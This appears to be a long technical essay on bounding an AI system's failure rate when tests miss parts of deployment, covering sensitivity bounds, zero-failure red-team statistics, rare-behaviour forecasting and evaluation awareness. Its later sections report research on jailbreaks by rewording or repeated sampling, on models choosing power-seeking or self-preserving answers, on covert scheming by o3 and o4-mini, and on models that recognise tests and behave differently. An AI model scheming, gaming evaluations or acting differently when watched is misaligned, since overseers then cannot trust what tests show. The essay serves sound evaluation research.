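Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, OpenAI's language model, on MATH and both altered versions. They expected the model to have seen the original problems in training but not the altered ones. They tried six representations for computing weights and predictions. Two counted terms from word lists for categories such as emotion (LIWC and Empath), three came from older language models (BERT, RoBERTa and MiniLM), and one came from GPT-4.1.

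The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic on both altered versions, and more so on the hard one. The researchers then raised the parameter product until the worst-case figure equalled GPT-4.1's real performance. For every representation, the hard version required a much larger product than the simple one.

This last step used the correct answers to the altered problems, which an evaluator would not have before deployment. It also could not fail, because whenever the adjusted estimate is too optimistic, dividing the gap by σ·ν gives a product that closes it exactly. The experiment therefore shows which values would have been enough, but not whether anyone could have chosen them beforehand. Lin and colleagues say that the bound gives a more accurate picture if the analyst chooses plausible values.

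Their results give a reason for doubt, because an evaluator who had fitted the product on the simple version, where answers were available, would have chosen a value far too small for the hard version. Both sets of edits look minor, and the evaluator would have needed to understand the mathematics to see which ones were not minor.

The representations also differed in ν². On the hard version, most had a value near 1.2, which would normally suggest that the tested and untested problems are much alike. The problems are known to differ, so Lin and colleagues conclude that these representations missed the difference. A low ν² can therefore mean either that two groups are similar or that the representation is too crude to separate them.

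GPT-4.1's own representation had a much larger ν² and required the smallest product, which the researchers take as a sign that it omits the least. A smaller product can still permit a larger error, because the bound multiplies it by ν. With σ at 0.14, a product of 0.05 and a ν² of 12 permit an error of 2.4 points, more than the 1.5 points in the company's example.

### Choosing the parameters by hiding known features

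Analysts can get a rough idea of plausible values by removing a recorded feature, measuring how much the estimate changes, and asking whether an unrecorded feature could plausibly matter as much.

Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate this with American workers whose employers offer a 401(k), a tax-favoured retirement savings plan. After adjusting for recorded features, they estimate that eligibility raises a worker's net financial assets by about $9,000. An omitted employer characteristic as strong as workers' income could overturn the finding that the effect is positive, but one a quarter as strong could not. They argue that hardly any employer characteristic would explain more of people's job choices than pay does. No recorded feature gave a correlation ρ above one half in magnitude, which supports using a less pessimistic value than 1.

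The company can do the same with language. If it ignores language and every other feature, its estimate for the untested group is 2%. With language the estimate is 5.7%, so leaving language out causes an error of 3.7 points. Here σ is 0.14, and ν is 1 because every weight is equal without features. The product is therefore 0.037/0.14, or about 0.26.

Now suppose the company uses language but worries that its logs omit another, equally strong feature. With language included, σ falls slightly to 0.138 and ν rises to 1.8, because the few tested non-English requests now carry large weights. With a product of 0.26, the error could then be as large as 6.5 points. The untested failure rate could reach 12.2% and the overall rate 5.05%, just over the limit. To approve the assistant on this basis, the company would have to argue that nothing missing from its logs matters as much as language.

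That argument is harder to make than the one about income. Economists have spent decades studying how people choose jobs, but nobody understands as well why an assistant fails on some requests. Companies also record the features that are easy to record, so the features they can hide are not a fair sample of the ones they didn't record.

For models that already use the best available representation, Lin and colleagues suggest removing part of it and measuring the loss. This can fail in the case that prompted their work, because if the representation never captured which method a problem needs, removing other parts of it cannot show how much the method matters.

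Their training experiments show how much the right value can vary. They trained simple models to do well under the bound and checked which product gave the best results on the target data. The best product was about 0.8 for rating the emotional tone of sentences, where the two groups differed in what the writers had intended, and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech on one social network after training on another. The company's tipping point of 0.65 falls between these values, so the company cannot take a typical value from such studies.

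### A limit on the likelihood ratio

Medical researchers have the same problem when they apply a trial's results to patients who were not in it. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) limits how much outcomes may differ between the trial and the target population, without describing the omitted variables that cause the difference. Among people with the same recorded features and treatment, each outcome must be between 1/Λ and Λ times as likely in the target population as in the trial. If Λ is 1, the outcomes are missing at random.

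Every trial result gets a weight between 1/Λ and Λ, and the weights must average 1. The worst case is easy to compute by sorting the results, giving the worst ones the largest permitted weight, and reducing the other weights to compensate. Suppose the company has tested 700 requests and seen 14 failures, and chooses a Λ of 6. Each failure counts six times, so the worst-case failure rate is 84 out of 700, or 12%. The 686 successes need an average weight of about 0.9 to compensate, which is well above the minimum of 1/6.

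For a yes-or-no outcome with a tested rate of r_T, the limits on failures and on successes together give

r_U ≤ the smaller of Λ·r_T and 1 − (1 − r_T)/Λ

The first expression is smaller whenever r_T is at most 1/(1+Λ). At a tested rate of 2%, this holds for every Λ up to 49. So for rare failures, limiting the likelihood ratio to Λ is the same as assuming that the untested group fails at most Λ times as often. The company's tipping points also stay at 6 with one cell and about 2.1 with two. Dorn and Yap (2024) point out in *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* that, for yes-or-no outcomes in general, limiting this ratio is equivalent to limiting the average outcome. They also show that removing the upper limit recovers Manski-type bounds.

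The two methods differ when failures are common. At a tested rate of 40%, a multiple of 2 gives 80%, while a Λ of 2 gives 70%, because successes must remain at least half as likely as in testing. The likelihood-ratio method also works for graded outcomes, such as the severity of a harmful answer. For these, a multiple of the average doesn't show how the worst cases change.

Asiaee and colleagues tested their bounds only on simulated data. In the main simulation, with Λ set to 2, their intervals always contained the true effect and were less than a fifth as wide as the no-assumption bounds. Ordinary confidence intervals that ignored the shift contained the true effect about half the time with 200 trial participants and less than 10% of the time with 5,000.

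As a heuristic for choosing Λ, the researchers suggest comparing outcomes between recorded subgroups, such as younger and older patients. For the company, comparing tested English requests with tested requests in other languages gives a ratio of 8, far above either tipping point. Setting Λ to 8 is pessimistic because it allows the untested group to differ from the tested group as much as the two language groups differ from each other.

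A limit of this kind must also hold for every combination of recorded features. If the assistant fails ten times as often on untested requests in one rare language, a Λ of 2 is wrong, even if that language hardly changes the overall rate. Chernozhukov and colleagues make a similar objection to older methods that limit the largest change in the odds of treatment. Their bound depends only on averages, so a rare exception has little influence on it. But a safety team can discuss "at most twice as often" with people who know the product, few of whom would have an opinion on whether ρ·C_Y·C_D is above 0.26. The simple multiple is more practical for a company with rare yes-or-no failures and no convincing feature to hide.

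### What lack of overlap does to each bound

All of these methods need overlap, and they fail in different ways without it. Suppose 10% of the company's untested requests are in Yoruba. The table shows how the omitted-variable bound changes as Yoruba becomes rarer in the tests, assuming σ is 0.14, the parameter product is 0.1 and there are no other recorded differences.

| Share of tested requests in Yoruba | ν² | Permitted error |
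|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 | 1.9 points |
| 0.1% | 10.8 | 4.6 points |
| 0.01% | 100.8 | 14.1 points |
| None | Infinite | No limit |

The bound in the third row is already looser than one that assumes nothing about Yoruba requests. These requests are a tenth of the untested group, so even if all of them failed, they could add no more than 10 percentage points to its failure rate. When few or no tests cover a kind of request, it is better to use the no-assumption bounds for that kind and the omitted-variable bound for the rest. If no tests are in Yoruba, this gives a failure rate of up to 13.1% for the untested group and up to 5.3% overall.

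Estimates of ν² from real data are finite, but they can be negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. Lin and colleagues obtained a large negative value on the hard problems when they used the Empath word lists. Applied here, Chernozhukov and colleagues' estimator would take twice the average weight among untested texts and subtract the average squared weight among tested ones, so a few enormous weights can make the result negative. Lin and colleagues interpret the negative value as a possible sign of a severe lack of overlap.

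Analysts often *trim* such weights by capping them, which Asiaee and colleagues say often helps when overlap is poor. Trimming makes the estimate more stable, but it also reduces the influence of the kinds of request that the tests covered least.

ν² reflects only what the representation contains, so it cannot reveal a lack of overlap in an omitted variable. The mathematics experiment may be an example. If GPT-4.1 had seen every original (tested) problem in training and none of the altered (untested) ones, the weights needed to account for this difference would be infinite, and so would C_D. The fitted product would still be a finite number that closes the gap, but it would not measure the strength of anything.

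A likelihood-ratio limit multiplies a tested rate, so it can't be used for a kind of request that is missing from the tests. The range for Yoruba would again be 0% to 100%. The limit also doesn't work if the tested failure rate for some kind of request is exactly zero but untested requests of that kind do fail, because no finite Λ can describe the change. Dorn and Yap rule out this second case by assuming that every outcome possible in the target population is also possible in the observed one.

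An evaluator who finds no failures cannot tell whether that assumption holds. Because Λ limits a ratio, it then gives an upper bound of zero. If the predictor gives every request a failure rate of zero, the estimated σ is also zero, so the omitted-variable bound on the error is zero for any parameters the evaluator chooses.

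## Red-team tests that find no failures, and rare harms

An assumed multiple is useless after a test with no failures. Such results are common in *red teaming*, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system do something harmful. Some red teamers work through a fixed list of prompts, such as the 520 in the public benchmark AdvBench, while others adapt each attempt to the system's last answer. If a harm is rare, even a large test may miss it. According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 sampled runs per model typically contain no failure, which puts an upper limit on the failure rate but does not measure it.

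### An upper limit for zero failures

Evaluators can apply the multiple to that upper limit instead of to zero. Suppose they draw n requests independently from the tested group, whose true failure rate is r_T. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − r_T)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − r_T)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − r_T) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − r_T) is close to −r_T, so

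r_T ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Doctors have the same problem with new operations and drugs. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 paper by Eypasch and colleagues that recommends reporting such limits for complications that have not yet occurred.

For n = 520, the limit is 0.57%. Suppose the invented company's evaluators drew 520 requests at random from the tested 70% of its traffic and saw no failures. With a multiple of 5, as in a range-of-bias analysis, the overall failure rate is at most about

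0.7·0.57% + 0.3·5·0.57% = 1.3%

The tipping point is a multiple of about 27. The table adds other test sizes and the no-assumption upper bound.

| Clean tests (n) | Upper limit on r_T | Overall rate, k = 5 | Overall rate, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 6.5% | 32.1% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 1.3% | 30.4% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.3% | 30.1% |

A limit of 5% suits ordinary mistakes better than catastrophic ones. If the company would accept a certain harm in at most one request in 100,000, it would need about 660,000 clean tests, even with a multiple of 5. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard exact method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, puts the lower limit on the rate of harm at zero when no harmful answer appears. A clean result therefore cannot show whether a harm is rare or absent.

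### Adding sampling error to bounds

When a test does find failures, the bounds need a margin for sampling error at both ends. The usual method is a confidence interval that Imbens and Manski published in 2004, which *Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026) calls a standard tool. It lowers the lower bound and raises the upper bound by z standard errors each. For 95% confidence, z solves

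Φ(z + Δ/σ) − Φ(−z) = 0.95

where Δ is the estimated distance between the bounds, σ is the larger of their two standard errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) explains why z lies between 1.645 and 1.96. If the bounds coincide, the interval is an ordinary one, which must allow for errors on both sides, so z is 1.96. If they are far apart, the true value can be close to only one of them. Only an error at that end could exclude it, and 1.645 is enough.

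In the original example, the company saw 14 failures in 700 tests. Each no-assumption bound has a standard error of 0.37 percentage points, so allowing for sampling error widens the interval only slightly, from 1.4%–31.4% to 0.8%–32.0%. Sampling error matters much more if the company assumes that the failure rate in the untested part is 1 to 1.5 times the rate in the tested part. The bounds are then 2.0% and 2.3%. With z at about 1.77, the interval runs from 1.1% to 3.4%, and most of its width comes from the small sample.

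A simpler version of the method applies when the analyst knows the missing share in advance, as a company would if it counted the requests in its logs. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* found nearly identical intervals with both versions. Estimated bounds can cross by chance. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) gives an example where the estimated lower bound was 0.343 and the upper bound 0.331. Its method still produces a usable interval, from 0.318 to 0.356.

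These formulas don't work when a test finds no failures, because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval includes no margin for sampling error. Evaluators then need the exact limit from the previous calculation.

### How much evidence a clean result carries

Kaur, who works in the research unit of the security company APIsec, asks how far a clean result should change someone's opinion of a model. She compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is only half of p. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

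[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

The table gives the number of clean prompts needed when p is 1%, for three different standards.

| Standard | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
| The odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 |
| A model with the higher rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 |
| The odds of the higher rate fall to a tenth | 458 |

AdvBench is large enough to meet all three standards. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the number of prompts each standard requires rises about tenfold, so AdvBench meets none of them. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts about 95% of the time.

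For very rare harms, the necessary test becomes too large to run. Kaur supposes that the largest feasible benchmark has 100,000 prompts and applies the weakest standard, which is that a test with no failures must halve the odds that a model fails at a given rate rather than half as often. No feasible benchmark can then meet the standard for a harm rate below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. For such harms, she recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks, though she does not claim that any particular harm is this rare. Her choices affect the threshold, but not enough to make small tests sufficient. For example, using a model that never fails as the comparison would only halve it.

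She calculates that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure in those prompts. This comparison is easy to misread, because both results favor the lower rate. A model with a 1% harm rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even one failure is fewer than expected. A single failure favors the higher rate, p, only when p is below about 0.27%.

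### When 520 tests count for fewer

The rule of three requires independent tests, and benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 520 prompts are worth about 153. The upper limit rises to roughly 2%, and the company's overall limit with a multiple of 5 rises from 1.3% to 4.3%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for formal reports.

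*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that repeated answers to one prompt are not always independent either. Evaluators who sample repeatedly can also count failures per prompt or per response. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts for Claude 2, and its model card reported that 4 of the prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

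Adaptive red teaming reduces the number of trials further. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial by Kaur's count. If five such campaigns found no failures, the upper limit on the chance that another would find one would be 45%.

A few skilled campaigns can still be more informative than thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single clean campaign, meaning one that finds no failures, cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 fixed prompts. If the campaign would succeed 85% of the time even against an acceptable model, five clean campaigns provide less evidence than the single one in the first case. Evaluators can estimate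 the success rate against an unsafe model by attacking a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, but Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the result.

### The precedent of untested people in the Covid-19 pandemic

A *directional assumption* states which of two groups has the higher rate, but not by how much. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used one to bound the rate of infection. Their calculation for Illinois on 6 April 2020 went as follows.

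1. About 0.5% of the population had had a test, and 19.5% of those tests were positive.
2. The researchers treated positive results as correct but assumed that 10% to 40% of people with negative results were infected. The infection rate among tested people was therefore at most 0.195 + 0.4·0.805 = 51.7%.
3. To get a test, people usually needed symptoms or close contact with a confirmed case. The researchers therefore assumed that untested people were infected no more often than tested people, so the limit of 51.7% applied to them too.
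4. For the lower bound, they allowed that no untested person was infected and counted only infections among tested people.

| Place | Share tested | Positive tests | Bounds on the infection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% to 51.7% |
| New York | 1.7% | 40.8% | 0.8% to 64.5% |
| Italy | 1.2% | 18.4% | 0.3% to 51.0% |

Without the directional assumption, each interval would have been more than 98 percentage points wide. The assumption roughly halved the intervals for Illinois and Italy. Most of the remaining width came from doubts about test accuracy. If negative results had been as reliable as positive ones, the upper bound for Illinois would have been 19.5%.

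Graders can make the same kind of error in a red-team test. Suppose the company's grader marked all 520 answers safe, but up to 1% of the answers it passes are harmful. The upper limit on the tested failure rate then rises from 0.57% to about 1.6%, and the overall limit with a multiple of 5 to about 3.5%.

Manski and Molinari reported no sampling error because their data were complete counts of the tests in each place. Bounds based on red-team tests still need a margin for sampling error.

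### Whether red-team prompts are harder than ordinary requests

Evaluators can make a similar argument about AI. Red teamers choose requests that they expect to cause failures, so ordinary requests should cause fewer. If the 520 clean prompts came from a public benchmark instead of the company's traffic, all of the traffic is untested and u is 100%, but the directional assumption would still limit the overall failure rate to 0.57%. Kaur points out that without this assumption, or another linking the test to the deployment, the clean result puts no upper bound on the deployment's failure rate, because every failure could come from a kind of request that the test hardly ever includes.

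The argument is plausible for harms that occur only when a user wants them. Someone asking for a cake recipe is unlikely to receive instructions for making a nerve agent. But a deployment also includes attackers, who may be better at finding failures than the people who wrote the benchmark. *SCARCE* (2026) therefore estimates the rate of safety violations for a population in which a small fraction of users are adversarial. If attackers send 1% of the company's requests and the 0.57% limit holds for them, they add at most 0.006 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The overall rate then depends almost entirely on the other 99% of requests, none of which resemble the test.

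Rewording a request can also make a model more likely to give a harmful answer. Developers can train a model to refuse the wording of a published benchmark, and Kaur cites attacks that get past such training by putting a request in the past tense or translating it. Rewording can have a large effect even when it isn't designed to. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used another model to rewrite harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance for the most successful of 25 rewordings. A benchmark that contains only the original wording would make the model look far safer than it is for people who phrase the request differently.

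Ordinary use also produces failures that tests about weapons or hate speech do not measure. Angell and colleagues found that models sometimes invented facts or flattered the user when asked leading but harmless questions. Finding no failures on harmful requests puts no upper bound on those failures, even if every benchmark prompt is harder to refuse than anything a normal user would write.

Measurements of text similarity cannot show whether benchmark prompts or real requests cause more failures. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user requests. On two measures, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests, which shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic. The comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, because the researchers had no large public collection of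 attack traffic.

The Covid-19 assumption was more credible because the testing rules selected people with symptoms, which infection causes. Red-team prompts have no comparable link to failure when the developer has trained the model on similar prompts. The link may be even weaker if the model recognises that it is being tested.

### When untested use is riskier

For some uses, the opposite assumption should apply. An attacker who fails once can try again, and the chance of at least one success cannot fall as the number of attempts grows. Angell and colleagues gave several small models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. They first generated one answer to each request by always choosing the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers at random. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

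| Model | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from grading errors. If the automated judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would eventually appear to succeed, even against a perfectly safe model. Only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B ever produced a flag, which suggests that the judge wrongly flagged fewer than one in 10,000 safe answers, at least for that model.

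The average success rate of single attempts is not enough to predict the success rate of repeated attempts. If every request has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed on about 63% of requests. If 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, 100 attempts will still succeed on only 1% of requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a few attempts per request to estimate how the chance of success varies between requests, and from that calculates the success rate for a larger number of attempts. A test with no successful attempts would provide almost no information about this variation.

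A multiple of 5 may be far too small for longer tasks, because they repeat the same risk at each step. If the 520 clean tests each had one step and the untested tasks have 50, with the same independent chance of failure at every step, then the limit of 0.57% per step allows up to 25% of the long tasks to fail, 44 times the tested limit.

A new tool can cause a kind of failure that was impossible in the test, so no multiple of the old rate is guaranteed to cover it. If 2% of the company's traffic uses such a tool, applying the no-assumption bound to that traffic and a bound of five times the old rate to the other untested requests limits the overall failure rate to about 3.2%.

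In the original example, the overall failure rate is between 2% and 31.4% if untested traffic is at least as risky as tested traffic, and between 1.4% and 2% if it is at most as risky. The company must justify which assumption it makes separately for each part of its traffic, because one part may consist of simple questions and another of long tasks with new tools.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

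Deployment can expose failures that a test missed, even if both contain exactly the same kinds of request, because deployment involves far more requests. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of failure per request would fail about once a day if it received a million requests a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tries to predict such failures from a test too small to contain them.

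The method begins with each request's *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that a random answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. p can be above zero even if every answer the evaluators have seen was safe. The method then has three steps.

1. It converts each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. It takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line, ln S = a·ψ + b, where S is the share of requests with a higher score.
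3. It extends the line to rarer requests. The score that one request in n exceeds is −(ln n + b)/a. The formula printed by Jones and colleagues has the wrong sign before b, but the correct version follows from the line above it.

Suppose a test of 1,000 requests suggests that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Extending the line through these two points gives the following forecast.

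| Rarity of the request | Forecast elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They generated 100,000 requests for each subject, used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, p was the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This takes little computation to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method that assumed normally distributed scores were too low 72% of the time.

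The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Jones and colleagues also tested ordinary system prompts, the instructions that set up a model as, for example, a medical or sales assistant. They forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make Claude choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points overall, but by 14 points in the most important cases, where no prompt in the test had made the harmful answer more likely than the safe one.

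Later work has made the elicitation probabilities easier to measure. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. They can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but the method requires access to the model's weights. They also accurately forecast the highest risk among unseen requests, but they had split 25 rewordings of each question at random between the test and the simulated deployment, so almost every unseen request was a rewording of a question in the test.

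The forecast depends on the straight line continuing beyond the test. According to extreme value theory, the largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns, and the one called the Gumbel distribution produces such a line. Jones and colleagues expect this pattern by analogy with how language models improve during training, but do not prove that it holds. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, add that the test must contain the kinds of request that will be most dangerous in deployment. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred.

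Schwarzer and Niekum took real prompts sent to a chatbot and marked as toxic, and forecast the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, even though they had split the prompts randomly between test and deployment. In another experiment, they tested a model only on the mildest attacks and then exposed it to stronger ones. The squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled.

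Jones and colleagues also prove that two sets of requests can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. The invented company therefore cannot apply a forecast from its tested 70% to the untested 30% just because the requests look similar. In their forecasts, Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, and they leave adaptive attackers and new uses to later research.

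Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Such training could teach a model to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its answer, after the part that was scored. They checked for this in 8,064 longer answers from one of the larger models. The original version leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained version in none.

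## Models that behave differently when they recognise a test

In the earlier cases, observing an outcome did not change it. A household is food insecure whether or not an interviewer reaches it. But a language model may answer differently if something in its input suggests that it is being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes a test that put Mythos 5 in a simulated pharmacy, where a machine was about to dispense a blood thinner at ten times the normal dose. In its reasoning, the model called the situation a "classic agentic safety test", considered the correct behaviour for the test, and concluded that it should alert someone but not intervene. The evaluators learned what the model does when it thinks it is being tested, which may differ from what it would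 do in a real pharmacy.

### Why reweighting does not help

A model responds only to its input. Apart from random variation, it can treat two identically worded requests differently only if something else in the input differs, such as the accompanying instructions or tool results. If evaluators record only the requests, and the test contains the same requests as real use in the same proportions, every weight is 1 and reweighting leaves the test results unchanged. Recording the surrounding clues does not help if every test contains such a clue and no real request does, because the test and real use then have no overlap.

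The formula for the overall failure rate therefore needs another term. Let r_D be the rate at which the tested kinds of request fail in real use. Then

R = (1−u)·r_D + u·r_U

and the error of reporting the tested rate is

r_T − R = (1−u)·(r_T − r_D) + u·(r_T − r_U)

The first part of the error remains even if tests cover every kind of request. The invented company's no-assumption bounds of 1.4% to 31.4% relied on the tested 70% of traffic also failing 2% of the time in use. Without that assumption, the bounds are 0% and 100%.

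A multiple also has more effect when it applies to all traffic. The company's tipping point is 6, as before, if only the untested 30% can fail more often in use than the tests suggest, but it drops to 2.5 if every kind of request can.

### A lower limit on the error of passive testing

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint by Vishal Srivastava, gives a lower limit on the evaluation's error when tests rarely contain the condition that causes failures. That condition could be a sign that the model is in real use, or an ordinary one, such as snow for a self-driving car that engineers tested mostly in good weather.

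Suppose the condition is present in a share ε of tests and a share δ of real requests. Let L be the difference in average loss between requests with and without it. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, L is a difference in failure rates. For any method of estimating the average loss in deployment from m tests, the worst-case expected error is at least

(δL/4)·(1−ε)^m

The expected error is the average size of the error if the testing were repeated many times, and the worst case is the model with the largest expected error. The proof compares two models.

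1. Model A never fails. Model B gives the same answers as A except when the condition is present, and then it always fails. In deployment, A's failure rate is 0 and B's is δ, so L is 1.
2. The chance that none of the m tests contains the condition is (1−ε)^m.
3. When none does, the two models produce the same results, so any method must give the same estimate for both.
4. An estimate below δ/2 is wrong by more than δ/2 if the model is B. An estimate of δ/2 or more is wrong by at least δ/2 if the model is A.
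5. If A and B are equally likely, the estimate is on the wrong side at least half the time in these cases. Multiplying ½ by δ/2 and by (1−ε)^m gives the bound. The error for the worse of the two models cannot be smaller than this average.

The table uses δ = 0.3, L = 1 and ε = one in a million.

| Number of tests (m) | Chance that a test contains the condition | Minimum worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
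| 520 | 0.05% | 7.5 points |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 6.8 points |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 2.8 points |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 0.4 points |

The true minimum is higher than the preprint's formula gives. For any single estimate, the errors for A and B sum to at least δ, so they average at least δ/2. Using this in step 5 doubles the bound, to 13.6 points for 100,000 tests. If ε is zero, the doubled bound is 15 points. This is half the width of the company's original no-assumption interval, so it equals the largest error an evaluator could make by reporting the middle of that interval.

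If a model recognises every test and fails only when it sees no sign of a test, ε is zero. The term (1−ε)^m then equals 1 however many tests the evaluators run, so the error does not shrink.

The theorem assumes that evaluators see only the model's outputs, draw their tests independently from a fixed distribution and have no data from deployment. For evaluators who choose each request based on earlier answers, the bound is instead (εL/4)·(1−mε), which is at most 0.000025 percentage points when ε is one in a million. Proving a large error for them too requires assuming that the condition depends on secret information they can neither obtain nor work out.

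The theorem also does not show that real models behave like model B. Srivastava constructs worst-case models and writes that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models resemble them. The preprint is unpolished, and one proof, about inspecting a model's internals, contains a failed calculation followed by a correction. The result for passive testing does not depend on that proof.

### How often models recognise tests

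Evaluators can count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a study with OpenAI on scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of anti-scheming rules before acting. According to OpenAI, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

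The rate at which the models mentioned testing also rose after this training, from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. In their summary of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, the researchers say that this increase probably caused part of the fall in covert actions. The rate rose much more, from 2% to 20.6%, during an experimental OpenAI training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Adding or removing remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" in a model's reasoning changed its rate of covert actions, so recognising a test affects behaviour, at least when the model puts that recognition into words.

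Worst-case bounds can limit how much of the fall in covert action could be due to models recognising tests. Suppose that o3 always mentions a test when it recognises one, and that the published rates all come from the same tests. Then 4.5% of the trained o3's runs do not show how it would act if it did not suspect a test. Even if it would have acted covertly in all of them, its rate would be at most 4.9%, well below the 13% before training. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training. At the end of the experimental run, the same calculation would leave the rate uncertain by up to 20.6 percentage points.

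These limits fail if models recognise tests without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for unspoken recognition in six open-weight models using *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and used it to separate real chats from prompts in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In every model, the probe at the best layer had an AUC above 0.7. Yet an AI judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to MASK prompts. The correlation between the probe's score and the judge's never exceeded 0.19 in magnitude.

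The probes may overstate recognition, because real chats and benchmark prompts also differ in subject and format. The correlation is low partly because the judge's scores are nearly always zero. Heidari and colleagues did not measure whether the models failed less often when they recognised a test, so the study provides no estimate of r_D.

Some evaluators have stopped relying on results they think test recognition has affected. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being in a test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic on why it did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios. The model had clearly recognised the test in all three basic scenarios, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent how it would behave in real situations.

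### More realistic tests

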